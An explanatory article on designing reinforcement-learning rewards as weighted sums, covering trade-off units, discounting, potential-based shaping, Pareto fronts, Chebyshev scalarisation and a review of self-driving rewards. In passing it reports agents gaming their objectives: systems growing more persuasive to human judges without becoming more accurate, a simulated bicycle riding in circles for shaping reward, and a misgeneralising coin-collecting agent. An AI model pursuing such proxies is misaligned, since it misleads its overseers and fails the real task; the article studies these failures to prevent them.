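# Specifying an agent's objective with reward weights, and the alternatives: constraints, preferences and natural language

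## What it means to give an agent its objective as a weighted sum

A reward weight is a number that sets how much one aspect of an agent's behaviour, such as speed or safety, counts in the score the agent learns to maximise. Designers use weights when they want several things at once. A delivery robot should be quick but should not run into people, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time against comfort and the risk of a crash. The usual approach is to score each aspect separately, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. Changing the weights then seems like a way to adjust the agent's behaviour. How well this works matters to engineers who want a robot to walk smoothly, and it matters for safety because an agent that maximises a badly balanced score can do harm while scoring well.

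### Agents, policies and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions work best. The system that acts is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. For a robot that carries parcels around a building, the state might include its position and sensor readings, the actions might be motor commands, and the reward might be +1 when it delivers a parcel and 0 otherwise.

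A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over a whole run, which may mean giving up reward now for more later. The total over a run is the return. Many algorithms count later rewards for less, a practice known as discounting:

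G = r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full, which makes sense for runs with a definite end. In tasks that go on indefinitely, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. The environment, the policy or both are usually partly random, so one policy can earn different returns on different runs. Standard algorithms therefore maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs.

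The designer uses the reward to define what counts as success, and the robot learns during training how to deliver the parcel.

### The weighted sum

Suppose the designer cares about n aspects of behaviour and has written a reward term for each, r₁ to rₙ. The weighted sum, which the technical literature calls linear scalarisation, is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where w₁ to wₙ are the reward weights. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the weights as positive numbers that add up to 1. Engineers are less strict. According to mjlab's *Rewards*, a page of documentation for a robot-learning toolkit, the software computes a weighted sum of all the terms at every step, and a negative weight turns a term into a penalty. The page's sample code gives a weight of 1.0 to a term for staying "alive" and −0.0001 to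 a term for the torques at the robot's joints. The two conventions differ only in bookkeeping. Flipping the sign of a term and of its weight changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every weight by the same positive number, because the ranking of policies stays the same. So n weights amount to n − 1 real choices.

Weighted sums are so common that people often use them without noticing. One standard test for learning algorithms asks a simulated humanoid to run. MO-Gymnasium's *mo humanoid* documents a version of this test that keeps two rewards separate, one for forward speed and one that is a penalty for control effort. Multiplying them by 1.25 and 0.1 and adding the results gives the ordinary single reward, so anyone who trains on the ordinary version is using those weights. For driving, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes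 the typical reward as a weighted linear combination of attributes such as safety, efficiency and comfort.

The weighted sum is popular mainly because standard reinforcement learning maximises a single number. Any two policies can be compared if each has a single expected return. With a separate return for each aspect of the task, one policy may be better on speed and worse on safety, and there is no fact about which is better overall without further information, which the weights provide.

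They also do so without any change to the algorithm. The return on the summed reward is

G = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ [w₁r₁(t) + … + wₙrₙ(t)] = w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ

where the sum runs over time steps and Gᵢ is the return on term i alone. Weighting the terms at every step therefore comes to the same thing as weighting their totals at the end, and the equality survives averaging over runs. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), which studies a much wider family of objectives, lists the weighted sum as the case that is equivalent to standard reinforcement learning. The step depends on the sum being linear. If the designer's score were, say, the smaller of two returns, it would not split up into a reward for each step in this way, and many ordinary algorithms would no longer apply.

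Shi and Knox (2026) give further reasons for the linear form in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They draw on Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that linear rewards are needed to keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, because any non-linearity can go inside the terms. For example, a designer who thinks one hard knock is far worse than several light ones can write a term that squares the force of each impact, and add it to the others with a weight. Linear rewards are also easier to interpret, since each weight belongs to a named quantity.

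In practice, designers usually choose the numbers by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The designer might set a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power output and a smaller penalty for each time step in which farmers go short of water, then train an agent, watch what it does, and change the numbers if the behaviour is unsatisfactory. They call this a "semi-blind manual process", because the designer sees only the behaviours produced by the settings tried and may stop at an acceptable one that is far from the best available.

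Using a single number reflects a more general idea, the reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward. As quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), the hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a scalar reward, a signal made up of one number at a time. This is disputed, and one reply is titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The hypothesis also differs from the claim a designer makes by choosing weights. Even if some reward exists for any goal, it need not be a weighted sum of the terms the designer has thought of, and nobody may know how to find it. The two ideas often appear together, however. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) criticises a well-known paper by David Silver and co-authors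 that includes "weighted combinations of objectives" among the things a scalar reward can represent.

### A delivery robot with three behaviours

Suppose a delivery robot works in a busy building, and its designer cares about how many parcels it delivers and how often it bumps into people or furniture. The robot has only three possible behaviours. The designer scores each as parcels minus w times bumps, which is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on parcels and −w on bumps. There is no discounting, so each behaviour's return is its total score for the hour.

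| Behaviour | Parcels per hour | Bumps per hour | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Moderate | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At w = 1 a bump cancels out one parcel, and Fast wins by 6 to Careful's 4. At w = 2 a bump cancels out two parcels, so Fast's score falls to 2. Careful still scores 4, because it never bumps into anything, and now wins. By changing one number, the designer has switched to a robot that delivers less than half as many parcels but avoids all bumps.

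Without its score columns, the table doesn't show which behaviour is best overall. Fast is best on parcels, Careful is best on bumps, and Moderate lies between them on both. But we can still rule out some behaviours. One behaviour dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Moderate would dominate a fourth behaviour, Clumsy, with 5 parcels and 3 bumps an hour, because Moderate has more parcels and fewer bumps. Nobody who cares only about parcels and bumps would have a reason to choose Clumsy. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other available outcome dominates. Fast, Moderate and Careful all lie on it, because switching from any one of them to another improves one objective and worsens the other.

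As long as the designer rewards parcels and penalises bumps, a dominated behaviour such as Clumsy can never have the highest weighted sum, because whatever dominates it scores higher. A behaviour on the front can also lose for every value of w, as Moderate does.

### Three questions about any set of weights

Suppose the designer trains the robot at w = 2 and it still bumps into people. The weight may be too low, or the problem may lie elsewhere. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates what the designer wants the system to do, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system actually does. The written objective may not match what the designer wants, or the system's behaviour may not match the written objective. In the second case, it helps to distinguish failures of training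 from failures to generalise.

The weights may not express what the designer intends. Setting w = 1 means that an extra parcel makes up for an extra bump, which the designer may not believe on reflection. The terms can also be wrong. If the bump sensor misses light contact with a child, no weight on its readings will protect the child. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of failure goal misspecification, and gives the example of an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no better at finding the right answer.

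Training may not find the best policy for the weights, because it improves a policy through many small adjustments and can settle on a poor one. The robot's table is based on the assumption that the algorithm will find Fast when w = 1 and Careful when w = 2. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Their reward was a weighted sum of three scores between 0 and 1, for correct syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. With equal weights, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.926 on syntax. When the researchers gave syntax 60% of the weight and the other two scores 20% each, its syntax score fell to 0.662, and the other two fell as well.

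Applying the 60/20/20 weights to both sets of averages gives about 0.86 for the model trained with equal weights and about 0.68 for the model trained with the 60/20/20 weights. Training on the 60/20/20 objective therefore failed to find a policy that scores much better on that same objective. These averages leave out invalid diagrams, which the syntax-heavy model also produced more often, so the true gap is wider. The weights probably don't explain the whole gap. Equal weights led to almost the same poor scores when Rombach and colleagues skipped an earlier stage of training on example diagrams, and a second model, Qwen 2.5 14B, showed no comparable drop when syntax got the extra weight.

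An agent that reliably earns high reward in training may still not pursue the objective in situations that training did not cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward was right, but in training the agent had earned just as much by going to that location as by going to the coin. The report calls this goal misgeneralisation. The delivery robot could fail in the same way if it learned in a building where people keep to the left of the corridors. A policy of always driving on the left would score well there at any w, but badly on a floor where people walk wherever they like.

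These failures can look identical from the outside, since the robot hits people in each case, but they have different remedies. If the old weight didn't reflect what the designer wanted, a new weight helps. If training stalled, the designer needs a different algorithm, a better starting point or more training, and a larger penalty may even make a good policy harder to find. If the policy failed to generalise, the designer needs to train it in more varied situations, and changing the weight while still training in the same building will do little.

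### Alternatives to fixed weights

Designers have other ways to state an objective. They can set a constraint, such as at most two bumps an hour, and have the agent do as well as it can on everything else within that limit. In preference learning, people compare examples of behaviour and say which they prefer, and an algorithm fits a reward to their choices. Designers can also state the objective in words, as an instruction or a list of criteria, and rely on a language model to interpret it.

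These methods can be combined. Shi and Knox, for instance, keep the weighted sum but do not ask the designer to name the weights. They show a person pairs of hypothetical outcomes, ask which outcome in each pair is better, and after each answer discard the weights that are inconsistent with it.

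## Writing the reward terms and working out what each weight trades

When the delivery robot's designer sets w = 2, one bump cancels out two parcels. A weight is an exchange rate that fixes how much of one quantity makes up for a unit of another, so it has units, in this case parcels per bump. Setting w to 2 therefore doesn't mean that safety matters twice as much as speed.

Fast scores 10 − 4w and Careful scores 4, so they tie at w = 1.5, and Fast wins at any lower weight. Suppose an engineer replaces the bump counter with a sensor that reports at every time step whether the robot is touching something, and each bump lasts five time steps. Fast now registers 20 contact steps an hour instead of 4 bumps, so its score becomes 10 − 20w and the tie moves to w = 0.3. Fast and Careful behave as before, and the designer wants the same thing, but if the weight stays at 1, each bump now subtracts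 as much reward as five parcels add, and Careful wins instead of Fast.

The size of a weight therefore reveals little until one knows what it multiplies. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a reward for the driving simulator CARLA that adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car is cancelled out by 0.02 millimetres of progress. Equal weights are no more informative, because the trade-off may already be built into the terms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a plain sum of driving terms gives safety the same weight as progress. Yet another reward that Knox and colleagues describe is an unweighted sum with −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination, so ten arrivals offset one collision.

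One way to choose the rate is to convert everything into money. Knox and colleagues point out that government agencies already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. It is harder to put a dollar value on frightening a passenger or breaking a traffic law.

A weight also values every unit of a term equally, which may be wrong. Suppose a driving reward is proportional to the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi. Changing the weight on progress can't capture that preference, so the designer has to rewrite the term.

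The exact rate often matters less than these examples suggest. The robot behaves the same way for any w from 0 up to 1.5. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports something similar for simulations of human arm movement. When the reward had no term for physical effort, changing the weight on distance to the target across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, probably because the distance term had little to trade against. When the reward did include an effort term, weighting it too heavily made the simulated person fail the task.

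### How a trade can change while the weight stays the same

A term that is added at every time step accumulates quickly. One of the reward functions in Knox and colleagues' review adds up to 5 for speed every tenth of a second and subtracts 10, once, for a collision, so two tenths of a second at the most rewarded speed offset a collision. Halving the time step would add the speed term twice as often but leave the collision penalty the same. Multiplying the speed term by the length of the step prevents this.

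Two terms can also count the same thing. Suppose the robot's designer sets a weight of −1 on bumps and another −1 on damage reports, and every bump produces a report. Each bump now cancels the reward from two parcels, which is enough to switch the robot from Fast to Careful, although neither weight would do so alone. Overlap is usually partial. Knox and colleagues give the example of a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty. Both count damage to the car, but only the collision penalty covers injured pedestrians, and only the repair-cost penalty covers ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the terms so that each outcome appears once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* adds that too many terms make tuning harder and can obscure the main task.

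Shi and Knox propose a more systematic way to avoid double counting. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, so one measure of trip duration can replace them. The designer then draws a graph showing which measured outcomes cause others. An outcome counts as covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered, and an algorithm finds the minimum-cost set of terms that covers everything. The method depends on a correct causal graph. It can also favour causes over results, so the reward may encourage a particular way of driving when the designer cared only about the outcome.

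Discounting changes how much late events count relative to early ones. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates how quickly rewards fade when a time step lasts a tenth of a second, as is common in driving research. With γ = 0.99, a reward 22.9 seconds away counts for 10% of its value, and one 45.8 seconds away for 1%. With γ = 0.9, those times shrink to 2.2 and 4.4 seconds, so a collision penalty of 100 counts as only 1 in a decision made 4.4 seconds before impact. For tasks with a definite end, Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the stated objective, but accepts that the learning algorithm may need it for stability.

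The rules for ending a run also matter. In a maze where every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the exit, the best policy takes the shortest route. If 2 is added to every reward, each step earns 1, and the best policy is to stay in the maze forever. Knox explains that adding a constant is safe when all possible runs from a given state have the same length, which is rarely true of tasks that end in success or failure.

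Penalties can have the opposite effect and make it worthwhile to end a run early. One driving reward in the 2021 review penalizes the car at every step for missing a target speed. Knox and colleagues calculate that a car that stays parked until time runs out scores about −3,711. A collision carries a penalty of 50 and ends the run, so a car that crashes at once scores far higher than one that stays parked.

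### Reward shaping

Designers sometimes add reward terms only to help the agent learn. If the only reward comes at the end of a long route, an agent that starts by acting at random may never find it, so the designer also rewards signs of progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can speed up learning but also change which policy is best.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward has a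 reward of 2 and a step back has a reward of −1. The agent then gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this without limit until the total exceeds the 100 for reaching the goal.

The fix is to subtract the bonus when the agent steps back. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and each move's reward includes the change in potential, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

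Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999, in the paper that Klassen's slides present, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let Φ (phi) be any function that gives each state a number, its potential. For a move from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, with each later step discounted in the usual way, the additions come to

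[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the two end terms remain. If the run goes on indefinitely, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the final term shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states formally, every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other addition is safe in every environment, although others can be safe when the designer knows more about the environment.

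Doubling the weight on a potential-based shaping term only doubles the potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged, so the weight doesn't set a trade-off. With any other shaping term, the weight sets how much the agent favors the behavior the term hints at over the outcomes the designer wants.

The guarantee can fail if a run stops after n steps, because the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains and depends on the agent's final state. A delivery robot whose potential rises as it nears a customer could then earn reward for ending the run nearby without delivering anything. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero in every state where a run can end. Extending the theorem can also go wrong. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how one group published a method for converting any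 reward into potential-based form, and another later showed that the conversion can change the best policy.

The theorem also doesn't ensure faster learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed depends on the potential the designer picks. The ideal potential is the return the agent can expect from each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew those returns would have little need to train an agent. The difficulty of choosing a potential may partly explain why, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has relied on direct shaping terms, which lack the theorem's guarantee.

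### A review of rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from venues that specialise in driving. They studied ten in detail, usually writing to the authors for missing information, and applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

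| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Shaping without a safety guarantee | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; of the 8 among them studied in detail, none discussed a guarantee |
| Outcomes in the wrong order | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 rewards failed |
| Loopholes that a trained agent exploits | No catastrophic cases; one paper reported cars keeping to the track centre at the expense of better lines |
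| Missing terms | No count |
| Redundant terms | No count |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 author teams who described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

To check how the rewards rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues calculated the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for one that stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten rewards. Under the CARLA reward, the car that crashes scores 501, nearly all of it for the 500 metres driven before impact, and the parked car scores 0.

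The two rewards that passed this test went on to a stricter one, which finds the collision rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. The break-even point, or indifference point, is the value of p that solves

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by David Isele and co-authors on crossing intersections. It gives −0.01 for every time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. In total, a crash scores −10.1, waiting until time runs out scores −1, and a successful crossing scores 0.8. The equation gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, and the crash adds half a crossing, so the car covers about 110 metres per collision. Any policy that crashes less often than that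 outscores a car that stays where it is.

The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, was the strictest of the nine. It scores driving the same as not driving when the car averages about 1 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimated how far American 16- and 17-year-olds drive between crashes when legally drunk. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would still score higher than not driving.

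These figures rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. All nine rewards give a successful trip a higher return than a crash, so they do not encourage an agent to crash when it can arrive safely. But when some risk is unavoidable, the agent has to weigh it against slowing down or not setting off, and a reward that barely counts collisions leads it to the wrong choice. The error is far too large for different assumptions about route length to correct.

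A designer might make the collision penalty lenient to help the agent learn, because a beginner crashes constantly and under a realistic penalty may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they would rather the designer write down the true collision weight and then either give the agent a better starting policy or begin with a small weight and raise it to the true value as the driving improves.

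The eight teams who described their process all started with a linear reward and adjusted the weights or terms until the trained agent drove acceptably. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) says that most driving research sets weights by expert knowledge, which in practice may be much the same process. Weights adjusted this way can overfit to one algorithm and one length of training, a problem that Serena Booth and colleagues later studied among expert designers. Knox and colleagues see nothing wrong with adjusting a separate shaping term by trial and error, or with changing the reward because watching the agent has changed the designer's mind about what the task is.

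### Checks to make before training

A designer can find many of these faults by hand, without a training run. The designer writes down a few possible runs, including a success, a failure and doing nothing, ranks them by preference, and then adds up the reward for each. If ranking the runs by total reward gives a different order, the reward is wrong.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. In the paper's driving example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is the order most people would choose. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten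 and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs these four options form, and the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Comparing only the three certain outcomes would have missed this disagreement.

There is some evidence that the coefficient helps. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Everyone saw the return of each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the others' rewards. The groups were small and results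 varied widely within them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

A designer can also use the indifference point to set the weight. With 10 for a success and 0 for staying parked, a crash return of −50 makes driving worthwhile as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If the designer will accept only one crash in a million trips, solving the same equation for the crash return gives about −10 million. The calculation is worth repeating on the rewards that the algorithm actually receives, because some training software clips large values, and normalising rewards, which is common with language models, can also change how they trade off. If the 10 and the −10 million each arrive as a single reward and the software clips them to 1 and −1, driving beats staying parked as long as fewer than half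 of all trips end in a crash.

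## Checking whether any weights can produce the wanted behaviour

Suppose the delivery robot's designer decides that Moderate, with 6 parcels and 2 bumps an hour, is the right compromise. Training produces Fast at w = 1 and Careful at w = 2, so the designer tries values in between. None of them will produce Moderate, and the designer could have worked this out with a little algebra before any training.

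Moderate scores 6 − 2w. It beats Fast when 6 − 2w > 10 − 4w, so w must be above 2. It beats Careful when 6 − 2w > 4, so w must be below 1. No value of w meets both conditions, so Moderate never scores highest.

Instead, the behaviour jumps straight from Fast to Careful as w passes 1.5, where the two tie. Bumps fall from 4 an hour to 0, and parcels from 10 to 4. A designer who had never seen the table might well blame the jump on an unstable training algorithm.

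### Why a weighted sum skips some compromises

For any weight w, the average of Fast's and Careful's scores is (10 − 4w + 4)/2 = 7 − 2w, which is 1 more than Moderate's score. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so either Fast or Careful always scores higher than Moderate. The same argument works with any number of reward terms. If an average of other outcomes is better than a given outcome on every term, no positive weights will make the given outcome the best.

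The outcomes can be plotted on a graph with parcels on the vertical axis and bumps on the horizontal axis, decreasing to none at the right. A straight line from Fast to Careful passes through 7 parcels at 2 bumps. Moderate has only 6 parcels at 2 bumps, so it lies below the line, in a dent in the Pareto front. Outcomes with equal weighted sums also lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on w. Maximising the sum means sliding that line up and to the right as far as it can go while still touching an available outcome. Whatever the slope, the last outcome it touches is never inside a dent. If Moderate delivered 7.5 parcels, it would lie above the line from Fast to Careful, and any w between 1.25 and 1.75 would select it.

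A dent of this kind is a concave region of the front. Hayes and colleagues distinguish the Pareto front from the convex hull, their name for the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. Fast and Careful are in both, but Moderate is only in the front.

A designer without a table of outcomes can still test whether a weight between two already tried would produce a new behaviour. Suppose training has found Fast at w = 1 and Careful at w = 2, and the two tie at w = 1.5, where each scores 4. Any behaviour's score changes linearly with w. So if a third behaviour scores lower than Fast at w = 1, lower than Careful at w = 2 and no more than 4 at w = 1.5, it can't score higher than both at any weight in between. The designer can therefore find out whether any weight between 1 and 2 would give something new with one more training run at w = 1.5, provided that the run finds the best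 policy for that weight.

Engineers have known about this limitation for decades. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, examined the weaknesses of the already standard technique of approximating the Pareto front by optimising many different weighted sums. For reinforcement learning, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, argued that systems should produce a set of solutions approximating the front, and that scalarisation has fundamental limitations as a way to find them. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) specify in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* that a weighted sum can't find deterministic policies whose expected returns lie in concave regions of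 the front. An agent that chooses partly at random can fill in those regions.

### Mixing behaviours at random

Suppose the robot flips a coin at the start of each hour and works as Fast on heads and as Careful on tails. Over many hours it averages 7 parcels and 2 bumps per hour. Moderate has the same number of bumps but delivers one parcel fewer, so if the designer accepts coin flips, Moderate is no longer on the Pareto front. Biasing the coin gives the other points on the straight line between Fast and Careful.

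The robot doesn't need to remember how the coin landed. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, and if it is stochastic it can choose its action at random at each step. For any such policy, we can work out how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less according to the discount factor. Its expected return on a reward term is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If we average the frequencies of two policies, a stationary policy that chooses actions in each state in proportion to the averaged frequencies will have exactly those frequencies. Its return on every term is therefore the average of the two policies' returns.

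The achievable expected returns therefore form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 proof of this by Haoye Lu and co-authors. It also cites their conclusion that, when all stationary policies are available, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is the best one for some choice of weights. The paper uses this result to justify training simulated robots on weighted sums.

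The existence of the right weight doesn't make it useful, however. If the robot works as Fast with probability p and otherwise as Careful, it averages 4 + 6p parcels and 4p bumps, and its score is

4 + 6p − 4pw = 4 + (6 − 4w)p

When w is below 1.5, the bracket is positive, so the best choice is p = 1, which is always Fast. When w is above 1.5, the best choice is p = 0. At w = 1.5, the bracket is zero and every p scores 4. The half-and-half mix is optimal at that weight, as the theorem implies, but so are Fast, Careful and every other mix. The reward therefore doesn't steer training towards 2 bumps an hour rather than 0 or 4. A designer who wants the mix has to set p directly or state the target another way, such as with a constraint on bumps.

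Convexity also means that the shape of the outcome space isn't always why a compromise is missing. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) argue that training is often the bottleneck on standard simulated-robot tasks. They found that in 36% to 53% of training steps, a change to the policy that helped one objective hurt another. If an action turns out better than expected for speed but worse for energy use, adding the two signals early leaves little to learn from. In their experiments, this cancelled up to 65% of the signal. Their method keeps the signals separate until late in each update, then adds them with the same kind of weights. On a simulated humanoid with two objectives, it achieved roughly twice the hypervolume of the best rival method. Hypervolume measures how much of the outcome space a method's solutions cover.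 Because the method still uses weighted sums, the gain can't have come from finding solutions in concave regions.

### When an average is not good enough

The robot that flips a coin has 4 bumps in half its hours and none in the other half, so it never has an hour with 2. That is fine if the designer cares about the monthly total, but may not be if each hour matters.

Suppose the building's manager counts an hour's parcels only if the robot bumped into things at most twice in that hour, and every hour goes exactly as in the table. Moderate is then worth 6, Careful 4 and Fast 0. The half-and-half mix is worth 2, the average of Careful's 4 and Fast's 0. Applying the manager's rule to the mix's averages of 7 parcels and 2 bumps would instead give 7, making the second-worst option look like the best.

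Hayes and colleagues call these two calculations expected scalarised returns (score each run, then average the scores) and scalarised expected returns (average the runs, then score the average). In their commuting example, someone with flexible hours can make up for a late day with an early one, so the average journey matters. Someone whose employer fines every late arrival needs each journey to be on time. With a weighted sum the two calculations always agree, so no choice of weights can specify which kind of commuter the agent is serving.

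Randomising may be unacceptable for other reasons too. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object if chance decided which medicine they received. In their reservoir example, a policy with some probability of opening the dam gates and draining the water onto the town below is unacceptable, however good its other outcomes are. Alternating between behaviours on a fixed schedule removes the randomness, but a robot that switched between Fast and Careful every hour would still have 4 bumps in every second hour. If the designer needs one deterministic behaviour with a tolerable result every time, the dents in the front are a problem again.

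### An experiment with concave fronts

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested what weighted sums miss in two small simulated worlds. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine loses 1 point per time step as it looks for treasure, which is worth more the further away it is. The paper used a version with a concave front and ten Pareto-optimal outcomes. In Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of shape on its way to a goal, and the true front is unknown.

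They compared three methods. The first used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action, and chose between actions with a weighted sum. The second replaced the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far an outcome falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and tries to minimise the largest weighted shortfall. This can select outcomes in a dent. If the ideal for the delivery robot is 10 parcels and no bumps, with weights of 1 on parcels and 2 on bumps, the largest weighted shortfall is 8 for Fast, 4 for Moderate and 6 for Careful, so it selects Moderate. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights and tracks a set of undominated outcomes as it learns.

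Shah and Jeewa varied the weights in steps of 0.1, keeping their sum at 1. This gave 11 settings for the two objectives in Deep Sea Treasure and 64 for the three in Four-Room. They repeated each experiment ten times.

| Method | Solutions in Deep Sea Treasure (10 exist) | Solutions in Four-Room (total unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 12 |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | 3 | 9 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | Not run |

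In Deep Sea Treasure, the weighted sum found only the two ends of the front. With discounting, the nearest treasure is worth 1 with a time penalty of 1, and the furthest is worth 18.61 with a penalty of 8.64. These tie when treasure has about 30% of the weight, so a perfect learner would choose the nearest treasure in four of the 11 settings and the furthest in the other seven. A finer grid of weights wouldn't have helped. One missed outcome, for example, has 13.71 of treasure with a penalty of 8.33, but the straight line between the two ends has the same treasure with a penalty of about 6.5, so at least one end scores higher whatever the weights.

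The weighted sum found only two of the ten solutions, but it still reached 97% of the true front's hypervolume because those two extremes cover most of the area. A designer who checked only hypervolume would not notice that every compromise was missing.

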